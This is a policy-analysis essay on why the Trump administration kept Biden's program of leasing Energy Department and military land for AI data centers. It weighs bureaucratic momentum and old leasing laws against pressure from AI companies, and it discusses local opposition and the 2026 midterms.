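Trump's Energy Department offered companies its own land and set almost the same dates as Biden had. The simplest explanation is that its staff continued work they had already begun. If so, the policy could continue without officials in the two administrations sharing a view about AGI, as long as staff had a list of sites, a law that let them lease the land, and superiors who didn't tell them to stop.

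### What makes a policy hard to leave

Political scientists call this kind of continuity path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguishes a loose sense from a strict one. In the loose sense, earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. In the strict sense, each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder.

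Pierson illustrates the strict sense with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it, adds another of the same color and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw changes the mix by less than one percentage point. The final mix could be almost anything, and it depends largely on luck in the first few draws. In politics, this means that changing course is easy at first but gets harder with time, even if the chosen path turns out to be a poor one.

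By this standard, Biden's infrastructure policy had had little time to become entrenched when Trump took office. The January 2025 order was six days old, and even in July no company held a lease under it. Trump could have ended the program easily. If path dependence in the strict sense kept it going, the source must have been older than the order, such as the land, the leasing laws or the offices that manage them.

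Stopping the policy has become much more expensive now that companies have signed long leases and financial guarantees at Portsmouth. Pierson's theory may therefore be more useful for predicting whether the policy will survive the next change of president than for explaining why it survived the last one.

### Which executive orders survive

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating how long things last and which factors make them end sooner. She found that how long an order lasts depends both on traits fixed when the president signs it and on later political conditions. In her theory, presidents are more likely to revoke orders signed by a president they disagree with. She also expects orders signed while the other party controls Congress to last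 longer, because the president has to compromise.

In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) corrected Thrower's data and extended them to nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. They report in the supplement that the original data named the wrong revoking president for 65 orders. They also found that many of the results changed direction or disappeared depending on which factors they controlled for. The result for disagreement between presidents was the most consistent. Revocation counts can also mislead. Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders in a single day in 1986, and nearly all of them were already obsolete, yet they account for about 23 percent of all revocations in Thrower's data.

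About 74 percent of the orders in the larger dataset have never been revoked. About 11 percent were revoked in the next presidential term, and a change of party raises that rate by roughly 4.5 percentage points. Lowande and Poznansky also found that later presidents revoked 21 percent of the orders that directly released, moved or set aside government assets, compared with 30 percent of the others. Revoking an order to sell a building, for example, does not return the building to the government once it has been sold.

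The January 2025 order would probably count as fragile. Lowande and Poznansky classify an order by what it does itself, so they treat an order that set procedures for privatizing federal infrastructure as easy to reverse because it did not sell any. Biden similarly told agencies to find sites and hold competitions but leased no land in the order. Republicans controlled Congress when he signed it, which in Thrower's theory should have made it more moderate and longer-lived. But Biden had only six days left in office and little reason to compromise.

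Trump also revoked orders much faster than his predecessors had. According to *Between Two Fires*, a follow-up to Thrower's study, Obama rescinded nine of George W. Bush's orders in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. In January 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one day. They included an order on hiring former AmeriCorps members that Biden had signed on January 16, two days after the infrastructure order, so Trump's staff had not overlooked everything from Biden's last week. On the day Biden signed the infrastructure order, Roll Call pointed out that it resembled the climate measures Trump planned to revoke. Its survival until July looks more deliberate than accidental, since Trump had said he would not rescind it.

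A policy can also outlast the order that created it. In 2015, Obama recalled grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles from local police. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but Lowande and Poznansky found that this had no practical effect on the supply of equipment, partly because the military had already destroyed much of what it recalled. The data center program also continued after Trump revoked the order behind it, although nothing irreversible had happened. Stopping it would have been easy, so momentum could have worked only by making it easy to continue too.

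### The same work under new names

If momentum explains the continuity, the same offices should have used the same legal powers to offer the same sites on the same timetable, under new names. The program should also have advanced furthest where officials had already done the most work.

The labels changed. Capacity Media's *DOE identifies 16 federal sites for fast-tracked data centre construction* reported that the Department of Energy's April 2025 announcement mentioned "new energy infrastructure" but did not explicitly mention clean energy. The department's Loan Programs Office became the Office of Energy Dominance Financing. In February 2026, according to the department's *Powering America's AI Future*, the renamed office closed a $26.5 billion loan package for two southern utilities to add more than 16 gigawatts of dispatchable power. Similarly, Trump's officials renamed AISI and told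 it to keep testing models.

The department had already missed Biden's deadline for inviting bids when it published its schedule in April, yet it barely changed his dates. Anyone writing a new schedule would probably have allowed more time at the end, so keeping the 2027 target suggests that staff worked from Biden's text.

### Who drew up the list of sites

The Department of Energy's work on data centers began before Biden's order. *DOE's Data Center Engagement Team* (2024), a slide deck from December, records that staff started meeting developers, utilities and local officials that spring. In the summer they published a guide to the department's programs, and in the fall they held events with the industry, including a nuclear workshop at Idaho National Laboratory, which Trump's officials later chose as a data center site. By December, the engagement team had support from every office in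 the department. The slides promoted the use of department land for clean power plants but did not mention putting data centers there. Biden added that idea to the department's work a month later.

At least one official worked in both administrations. In its April 2025 request for information, the Department of Energy named Neelesh Nerurkar, its director of infrastructure policy, as the contact for companies. Nerurkar had been a senior adviser at the White House National Economic Council under both Obama and Biden, according to his biography at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. He later became deputy director of the department's Office of Policy under Wright. He has also worked outside government, advising investors at a private research firm, according to the department's biography, *Neelesh Nerurkar*. Neither biography says when he returned to the department, so it is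 unclear whether he worked on the sites before Trump took office.

The department does not appear to have said who compiled the list of 16 sites. A news agency report in The Independent presented the list as a response to Biden's order. The list came out 79 days after Biden signed the order and 59 days after the Senate confirmed Wright. Information about land, power and water at each site had to come from the people who ran the site, so career staff and the contractors who operate the laboratories very probably supplied most of it.

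But this does not prove that the list came from the Biden administration. The department has a limited number of large sites, and the people who run them know them well. A new secretary who wanted data centers could have obtained such a list within two months without drawing on earlier work.

Existing offices also ran the competitions, so Trump did not need to create an agency or hire new land managers to find tenants. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reports that the department's cleanup and science offices and its nuclear weapons agency invited the first proposals in September 2025.

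### Why the cleanup program wanted tenants

The department's Office of Environmental Management cleans up the land and buildings left from decades of nuclear weapons work, including the old uranium enrichment plants at Paducah and Portsmouth. The office has several reasons to want new tenants. An empty site still costs money to guard and maintain, and nearby towns want jobs to replace those lost when the plants closed. Regulators can often accept a less thorough cleanup for industrial use than for housing, so an industrial tenant can help the office finish sooner. A tenant can also contribute money, as SB Energy has promised to do at Portsmouth.

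The old plants also suit large industrial users. Paducah could supply up to 3 gigawatts of power and 30 million gallons of water a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Energy Department Picks Federal Sites for AI Data Center Development* (2025). It also has nine miles of railroad track.

The Department of Energy's cleanup office says its search for tenants predates Trump's policy. Its web page *Beneficial Reuse* describes a pattern of cleaning land, transferring it to the community and bringing in industry, and says Trump's 2025 orders "did not create this dynamic" but gave it urgency and resources. The office has an obvious incentive to say this, since it would gain credit for a program the president favors. But it had already been giving up land for years. It has transferred 2,550 acres at Oak Ridge, and in 2023, under Biden, the nuclear company Oklo chose former federal land at Portsmouth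 for two reactors.

The cleanup office was therefore already looking for other tenants when it began considering data centers. In its review of the year, the Department of Energy (2025) described leasing surplus land at Paducah to the company General Matter for a uranium enrichment plant as "transforming liabilities into opportunities". When the White House promoted data centers on Superfund sites in July 2025, it was asking for something the cleanup office already wanted to do.

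Biden's Cleanup to Clean Energy program made a similar offer to power companies, covering 70,000 acres at five sites, according to Power Technology. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm argued that land once used for national security could serve that purpose again by producing clean energy. Tim Walsh, who runs the cleanup office under Trump, spoke in 2026 of putting federal land "back to productive use", according to the Department of Energy. The argument for his program, American Energy Hubs, is much the same, but the tenants are different.

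The two programs' sites only partly overlap. Idaho and Savannah River were in Granholm's program, and Trump's officials later chose both for data centers. But her other three sites, in Washington state, Nevada and New Mexico, were not among the 16 candidates. Paducah and Portsmouth, which now have two of the department's most advanced data center projects, came from the older effort to find uses for closed enrichment plants, not from the clean energy program. Earlier work did not guarantee progress, though. Oak Ridge has one of the longest records of reusing land, but the department has turned down data center proposals for the site for now.

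### Leasing powers older than both presidents

Neither president had to ask Congress for a new leasing law. The Energy Department has had power to lease property under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In 1993, when many weapons plants were closing and the towns around them needed new employers, Congress added the Hall Amendment, which the department later used at Portsmouth. The Interior Department's main land law dates from 1976. Because these powers come from statutes, Trump's officials could still use them after he revoked Biden's order.

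The military's leasing power is older still. Congress passed the original version of section 2667 in 1947, when the armed services had far more land and buildings than they needed in peacetime. Congress later let bases accept more types of in-kind payment, which made larger and longer leases attractive. The services used these leases for solar farms, among other things. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, the Air Force leased land for part of one of the country's largest solar and battery projects, which developers finished in 2024. In October 2025, the Air Force offered land for data centers at five bases, including Edwards.

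The two kinds of project require similar work from the base's real estate staff, who have to find land the mission can spare, check that buildings won't interfere with flying, choose a developer and agree on the rent. A solar lease also gives them experience with power lines and utilities. This makes momentum a plausible reason the Air Force could move quickly, even though its first notice cited only Trump's orders.

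These old laws do not explain the timing, however. Every president since 1993 could have used all of them, but none before Biden started a national program to put giant AI data centers on federal land. The laws made the policy possible for both administrations, but they would also have allowed a program to build factories or warehouses.

### Biden policies that ended

Several other Biden policies did not survive despite their institutional momentum, and some had more of it than the infrastructure order. The table compares three of these policies with the order.

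| Biden policy | Age when Trump took office | What Trump's officials did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 on AI safety | Almost 15 months | Revoked it on the first day | AISI, under a new name |
| January 2025 rule on chip exports | Less than a week | Announced its end in May 2025 | Older export controls, which Trump later loosened |
| Support for wind and solar on federal land | More than a decade, including earlier programs | Halted new wind approvals on the first day and tightened control over both in July 2025 | The land, the staff and the leasing laws |
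| January 2025 infrastructure order | Six days | Revoked it in July 2025 | Offers of land, most permit measures and the 2027 target |

Agencies had done much more work under Executive Order 14110 than under the infrastructure order. By October 2024, according to Biden's White House, they had completed more than 100 of the tasks in it. If accumulated work protected a policy, Executive Order 14110 should have been safer than the infrastructure order, whose first deadline had not yet arrived.

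The chip export rule, which would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, is a closer comparison. The Commerce Department issued it the same week Biden signed the infrastructure order, and both were meant to influence where companies would build the world's most powerful data centers. Two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the department announced that it was withdrawing it. The two policies were equally new and came from the same White House, so momentum cannot explain why Trump's officials abandoned one and pursued much of the other.

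Wind and solar power provide an even better test because the land and the agency stayed the same. In December 2024, the Bureau of Land Management completed a plan that made about 31 million acres in 11 western states available for solar applications. In his January 2025 order, Biden told the bureau to prioritize that land when choosing sites for power plants to serve data centers. Under Trump, the Interior Department required wind and solar projects on federal land to go through the secretary's office for approval. The bureau kept its land and legal powers, but its leaders now wanted it to find sites for data centers.

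Trump's officials also showed that they could break up parts of the Energy Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *New DOE Re-Organization Raises Uncertainty for American Science, Energy Innovation, and Affordability* reports that they dismantled nine offices. They renamed, merged or closed those working on clean energy and raised the status of AI, fusion and fossil fuels. Their 2026 budget request included no money for the department's solar and wind technology programs, according to the federation's *One Year into the Trump Administration*. The department argued that these technologies could now rely mainly on private capital, though it still wanted money for nuclear, coal and gas. Officials willing to make these changes could easily have dropped a list of 16 sites.

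### What the new leadership tolerated

A defender of the momentum explanation can reply that civil servants don't choose which policies survive. Civil servants keep offering their existing plans, and new leaders remove the parts they dislike. On this view, the July 2025 order was largely Biden's infrastructure policy without the parts Trump's administration opposed.

This explanation is plausible given how presidents write orders. In *Trump's executive orders can make change*, Thrower describes drafting as a time-consuming negotiation with agencies over an order's content. Officials who had worked on Biden's permit measures were probably still in their jobs when Trump's staff asked for ideas. That would explain why both presidents gave the Army Corps 180 days to answer nearly the same question about wetland permits.

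But the reply is circular if the only evidence that leaders tolerated a policy is that it survived. A fair test needs evidence of what they disliked beforehand. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI safety order, and Trump campaigned against Biden's climate policies. Neither the platform nor the campaign targeted the leasing of federal land to AI companies. Trump's later choices mostly matched these positions. He kept the policies on land leasing and permitting and dropped those on clean power and model testing.

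The rules on guarding model weights and screening investors fit less well. Trump had not campaigned against either, yet he left both out of the July order. At Oak Ridge, department staff still asked bidders about foreign ties and made tenants pay for their own grid connections, although Trump had dropped similar terms from his order. These are among the clearest signs of momentum in the program, because staff apparently kept the terms without an instruction from the president. Even so, a simpler explanation is that any careful landlord would want to know who its tenants are and avoid paying their costs.

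Trump did more than tolerate the land program. He called for it in his first week, pressed the department for a first site in May and widened the policy in July. He would have had no reason to do any of this if he were merely letting the staff carry on. Outsiders who wanted the order to last also argued for it on its merits rather than counting on inertia. The Atlantic Council argued that it deserved to survive under Trump because it could keep the country at the forefront of AI development.

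Momentum can explain why Trump's officials turned to old uranium plants, used decades-old leasing laws and kept a target date they had little chance of meeting, but not why they wanted data centers there. The same staff could have leased the land at Savannah River for solar panels, as their department had proposed in 2023.

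## Company demand and domestic politics as an explanation

The companies that wanted data centers under Biden still wanted them under Trump. If each president was mainly responding to their requests, the policy could have stayed much the same without any official believing in an AGI race or staying on from the previous administration. If this explanation is right, both orders should match what the companies asked for, and the companies should have made good use of what they got.

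### The September 2024 meeting

Biden's senior advisers met technology and power company executives at the White House on September 12, 2024. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company. That day the White House (2024) announced a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure, led by the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the deputy chief of staff's office, to coordinate policy across agencies. One of its jobs was to identify which existing legal powers could help data centers and where the government needed new ones from Congress.

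Two measures announced that day reappeared in both presidents' orders. The Permitting Council would draw up timetables for federal permits, and the Army Corps would tell developers which nationwide permits could speed up their projects. So part of what Trump kept from Biden dates back to a meeting with the companies. Chad Williams, who ran QTS, was one of the guests. In April 2026, QTS became the first company to get a data center into FAST-41.

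The announcement did not mention leasing federal land. The closest it came was a promise to keep sharing information about closed coal plants, which already have grid connections. The largest technology companies also reaffirmed their commitments to net zero emissions. Biden's later demand for clean power therefore imposed less on them than Trump's officials suggested, though hourly matching went well beyond a net zero pledge. When the task force met outside experts in October, they discussed how software could help connect clean power to the grid, according to the White House (2024).

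After the September meeting, OpenAI gave officials *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), a document arguing for campuses of five gigawatts each. It described a $100 billion project with two million chips and warned that investors' money would go to either American-backed or Chinese-backed projects, with "no third option." OpenAI later attached the document to a letter to a Commerce Department agency, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*.

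Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* reports that Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation, said that as an engineer he did not believe OpenAI's plan was feasible, least of all in time to matter for national security. Biden's officials still took the proposed scale seriously. When Biden signed his order four months later, Chhabra explained it by saying that leading developers would want sites of up to five gigawatts.

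### Stargate

On January 21, 2025, his first full day in office, Trump stood beside Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank as they announced Stargate. The new company planned to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX as the first shareholders. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Trump promised to "help a lot through emergency declarations" and to let the companies build power plants at their data centers.

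Son told Trump that the partners "wouldn't have decided unless you won". That is hard to reconcile with Ellison's statement at the same event that ten buildings were already under construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas. KSL's *Trump announces private-sector $500B investment in AI infrastructure* also cited a March 2024 report that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion project, already called Stargate, for 2028. Trump's victory may have persuaded the partners to promise more money, but OpenAI had been planning to build on this scale for most of a year.

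The timing of the event is good evidence for the company-demand explanation. Trump promised Altman help with electricity before the Senate confirmed his energy secretary, and only four months after Altman discussed the same problem with Biden's staff.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

The companies put their requests in writing during Trump's first months. In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the White House for exemptions from detailed NEPA review, loans, guaranteed government purchases and a transmission program as ambitious as the interstate highway program. A week earlier, Anthropic (2025) had proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It also asked officials to explore using federal property, set security standards for AI computing clusters and preserve AISI.

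That July, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) made a more detailed proposal. It recommended leasing Defense and Energy Department land for data centers, close to Bureau of Land Management land for their power supply, after a general environmental review of data centers. This was nearly the same design as Biden's order, but without most of the order's lease terms.

| What companies asked for | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
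|---|---|---|
| Faster environmental reviews | Mainly for federal sites | For projects on any land |
| Federal land | Offered with ten lease terms | Offered without those terms |
| Loans and purchase guarantees | A check of existing loan programs | A new initiative with no budget |
| Transmission lines | Use of existing federal powers to plan, finance or build them | Faster permits for lines that serve data centers |
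| Security standards for AI data centers | Required on federal sites | General national security clauses |
| Government testing of models | Required on federal sites | No provision |

The letters were written after Biden's order, so they can help explain only Trump's. His order matches them well on permits and finance. But OpenAI presented several of its financial requests as support for ideas the administration had already put forward, so the match does not show who persuaded whom. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* makes the stronger claim that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's March letter. Companies often make such claims, but the plan and the letter do overlap.

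Anthropic thought the government might eventually have to require testing, but OpenAI wanted a voluntary arrangement, perhaps through a "reimagined" AISI that would give companies a single point of contact with the government and protect them from state laws on frontier models. CAISI, AISI's successor, looks more like OpenAI's proposal, although it has no power to override state laws.

OpenAI (2025) replied to the Energy Department's request for information in May 2025, asking for sites with at least 300 buildable acres, simple leases, fast permits and cheap loans. But land was not its priority, and it said it would have to see the department's terms before it could tell whether building on public land would save time. OpenAI addressed the letter to Neelesh Nerurkar, who had attended the September 2024 meeting.

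Both presidents probably offered federal land because they could do so under existing law and at little cost. A president could not provide much of what the companies wanted, because Congress would have to pass a transmission act or new tax breaks, and states and counties control zoning. Biden and Trump faced the same requests with the same limited powers, so it is not very surprising that they chose some of the same tools.

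### Demand mixed with belief

One objection to this explanation is that the companies themselves invoked AGI and China. At the Stargate event, Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon", and Altman thanked Trump for making it possible "for AGI to get built here". In its March letter, OpenAI described an American industry approaching AGI and a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake it by 2030. Anthropic told the White House that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive in late 2026 or 2027. An official who sped up a permit after reading these letters may have wanted to help an important industry, or may have believed the forecast.

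Companies' beliefs about AI progress also affect how much power they want. In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic expected to use a two-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028, because it expected larger models to keep getting more capable. A company that thought progress was about to stall would have asked for much less power. An official who acted on Anthropic's request would therefore have been relying on its view of AI progress, even if the official had no opinion about AGI.

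Still, OpenAI's arguments to the government help a little to distinguish the two explanations. The company changed them to suit its audience. It promised Biden's officials "New Deal-sized" benefits and a cleaner grid, and it opened its March 2025 letter with a quotation from one of Trump's orders. Its 2024 pitch and its May 2025 letter about federal land both rely on jobs, growth and competition with China, and neither mentions AGI. If OpenAI had thought AGI was the argument that would win it federal land, it probably would have mentioned it.

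Chip exports are a better test of whether company demand explains policy, because a major company's interests conflicted with the goal of staying ahead of China in AI. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on sales to China, while Nvidia, the industry's most valuable company, opposed the controls that Biden imposed and Trump later loosened. Nvidia's demands therefore explain Trump's choice better than Biden's.

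### How much of the buildout is on federal land

The three Energy Department campuses that have developers would draw 12.8 gigawatts when complete: 10 at Portsmouth, 1.8 at Paducah and 1 at Savannah River. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in a forecast cited by Anthropic, estimated that all US data centers would draw between 74 and 132 gigawatts in 2028. That forecast is a safer comparison than the total for all announced data centers, which would be misleading because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project.

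| Capacity at the three federal campuses | Gigawatts | Compared with the national forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to open in 2028 | 0.8 | About 1 percent |
| On federal land when complete, if Portsmouth's buildings are spread evenly | About 3.5 | 3 to 5 percent |
| All three campuses when complete | 12.8 | 10 to 17 percent |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because the other two measure capacity that will open as late as 2032 against a total for 2028. The middle row is a rough estimate. It assumes that the 189 federal acres at Portsmouth hold buildings in proportion to their share of the roughly 2,900 acres SB Energy first described, but the company has since asked for less private land. The table leaves out military bases. If five bases each had the 500-megawatt minimum that the Air Force set for Davis-Monthan, they would add 2.5 gigawatts, though probably not by 2028.

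Nearly all the data centers that open by 2028 would very probably have been built without either president's offer of land. Builders were at work in Abilene before Biden signed his order. Bloomberg quotes NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, as saying in June 2024 that technology companies were already asking for five-gigawatt sites. NextEra is now the power developer at Paducah. Federal land may have determined that project's location, but whether it created the demand is much less clear, since the same customers could have gone elsewhere.

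Permits are harder to judge. Trump's measures apply to private land, so they could eventually affect many more projects than the leases do. But the new nationwide permits took effect only in March 2026, and the first data center entered FAST-41 in April. Both came too late to have done much for a building that opens in 2027.

Companies clearly wanted power and permits, and both presidents responded. But company demand does not easily explain the focus on federal sites, since most developers built on private land anyway. If demand alone had driven policy, the government might have spent less effort on old uranium plants and more on the grid.

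### What host communities get

Perhaps the sites appealed to politicians for other reasons, such as jobs. OpenAI expects the Portsmouth campus to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 long-term ones (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is 25 long-term jobs per 100 megawatts, compared with the 80 OpenAI estimated in its 2024 pitch to Biden's officials and the roughly 33 implied by the Energy Department's promise of 600 permanent jobs at Paducah.

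The pitch also claimed that building one five-gigawatt campus in Ohio would create or support almost 43,000 jobs. Only 14,000 of these were construction jobs. The rest were an economic model's estimate of the jobs supported by suppliers and by workers' spending. Such models usually leave out how the same workers and money would otherwise have been used, so they are better at showing who would benefit than how much a state would gain overall.

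Tax revenue is the industry's other main offer. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, warned after the midterms that communities with moratoriums could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies. But states often give part of that revenue away. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas exempts data centers from sales tax at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. A county that hosts a data center on federal land can't tax the land itself, so it depends on whatever payments it can negotiate, as Pike County did.

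Republicans represented all five of the Energy Department's main sites in the House when Trump's officials chose them, but that is weak evidence of political favoritism. The government had picked these places for nuclear work in the 1940s and 1950s, and a Democratic administration looking for large, secure sites with heavy power lines would have found most of the same ones.

### Local opposition

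Americans' opposition to local data centers grew quickly in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61 percent of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. Only 14 percent were in favor. Majorities of Democrats (69 percent), Republicans (54 percent) and independents (53 percent) were opposed. By the time the center published the results in August, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers.

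Other polls found even more opposition. In surveys by the news site Heatmap, opposition rose from 42 percent to 71 percent in nine months, according to TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* (2026). TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that it had reached 75 percent of registered voters by mid-August. Annenberg's figure may be lower partly because its wording let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter of them did.

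Pollsters disagree about why people oppose data centers. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First argues that the opposition reflects a growing concern about AI in general. The Annenberg results suggest otherwise, because views of AI's effect on the country barely changed while opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, and people who used AI heavily were about as opposed as everyone else. Electricity bills are a likelier cause. TechSpot reports that the share of people who blamed data centers for rising electricity costs rose from 28 to 53 percent over the same nine months.

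Trump responded by attacking communities that blocked data centers, accusing them on social media of choosing poverty. His critics suspect, with some basis, that using federal land is a way to bypass those communities. In July 2026, a news report excerpted by the environmental journalists' group SEJ listed overcoming local opposition among officials' aims. A year earlier, Anthropic had recommended federal land as a way of "avoiding the need for state and local zoning". Its concern was delay, since zoning can take years, but exempting developers from zoning also removes a county's power to reject a project.

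The charge does not explain how the program began. Biden offered the land in January 2025, before opposition had become a national issue, and he told agencies to favor sites near communities that wanted a data center. Officials also have not used their exemption from local rules everywhere. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the two counties around Oak Ridge adopted two-year moratoriums in 2026. These do not apply to the Energy Department's sites, so the department could have gone ahead, but it turned down its bidders. It did not cite local opposition as a reason.

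Federal land is also an incomplete way around a hostile state, since the Portsmouth and Paducah projects both still need approvals from state regulators.

### The November 2026 midterms

Data centers became a campaign issue across the country. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned them, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Of the 34 winners in governor's races that the Associated Press had called, 32 supported stricter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Some Republicans ran against data centers too. Wisconsin's incoming Democratic governor, David Crowley, endorsed a moratorium only after his Republican opponent attacked him on the issue.

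Voters also decided directly on local measures to restrict data centers. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, count 47 such measures, 21 in Ohio, and report that 44 passed, though officials were still counting some votes. They work for an advocacy outlet that favors regulation, but Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) also counts dozens of successful measures. The places that voted were not typical of the country, because opponents there had already organized well enough to put a measure on the ballot.

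The parties in Congress have moved apart on data centers more than on other AI issues. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members from 1 for skeptics to 5 for boosters. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, while their averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Republicans now provide most of the support for a policy that a Democratic president began.

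Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters. This is weak evidence that their position on AI hurt them, because Republicans lost badly across the country and most of them lean toward boosting data centers. Many of the losers would have been boosters even if no voter cared about the subject. ABC News notes that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters.

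Even so, the election results are evidence against the idea that federal campuses win votes. Republican senators lost their seats in Ohio and South Carolina, the states that host Portsmouth and Savannah River. In South Carolina, the winner's ads accused the incumbent, who had received $4.5 million from AI interests, of caring more about the president's data center than about the cost of living. Electoral advantage is therefore a poor explanation for why Trump continued the land program in 2026, though it explains his Ratepayer Protection Pledge much better.

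### The fall in AI shares

Two days after the election, the Nasdaq, which includes many AI-related stocks, fell to 11 percent below its earlier level, according to ABC News. The report described the election of data center skeptics as an added challenge for stock markets that the AI boom had lifted.

Federal projects are exposed to the markets because the government supplies land and permits but the developers have to raise nearly all the money. A long slump would especially hurt Portsmouth, because SB Energy has to borrow so much before OpenAI pays rent. No developer on a federal site appears to have announced a delay because of the fall in share prices, but a month is too short to tell whether the fall will cause delays, since companies usually arrange financing well in advance.

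Later in November, shortly after the group Veterans for Public Lands called for a halt to data centers on public land, the Army offered 25-year leases for them on nine bases. It did address some of voters' complaints. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that the Army will reject any data center without its own power plant and wants developers to avoid drawing water from aquifers. Proposals are due on January 18, 2027, and their number will give a first indication of whether developers can still raise the money.
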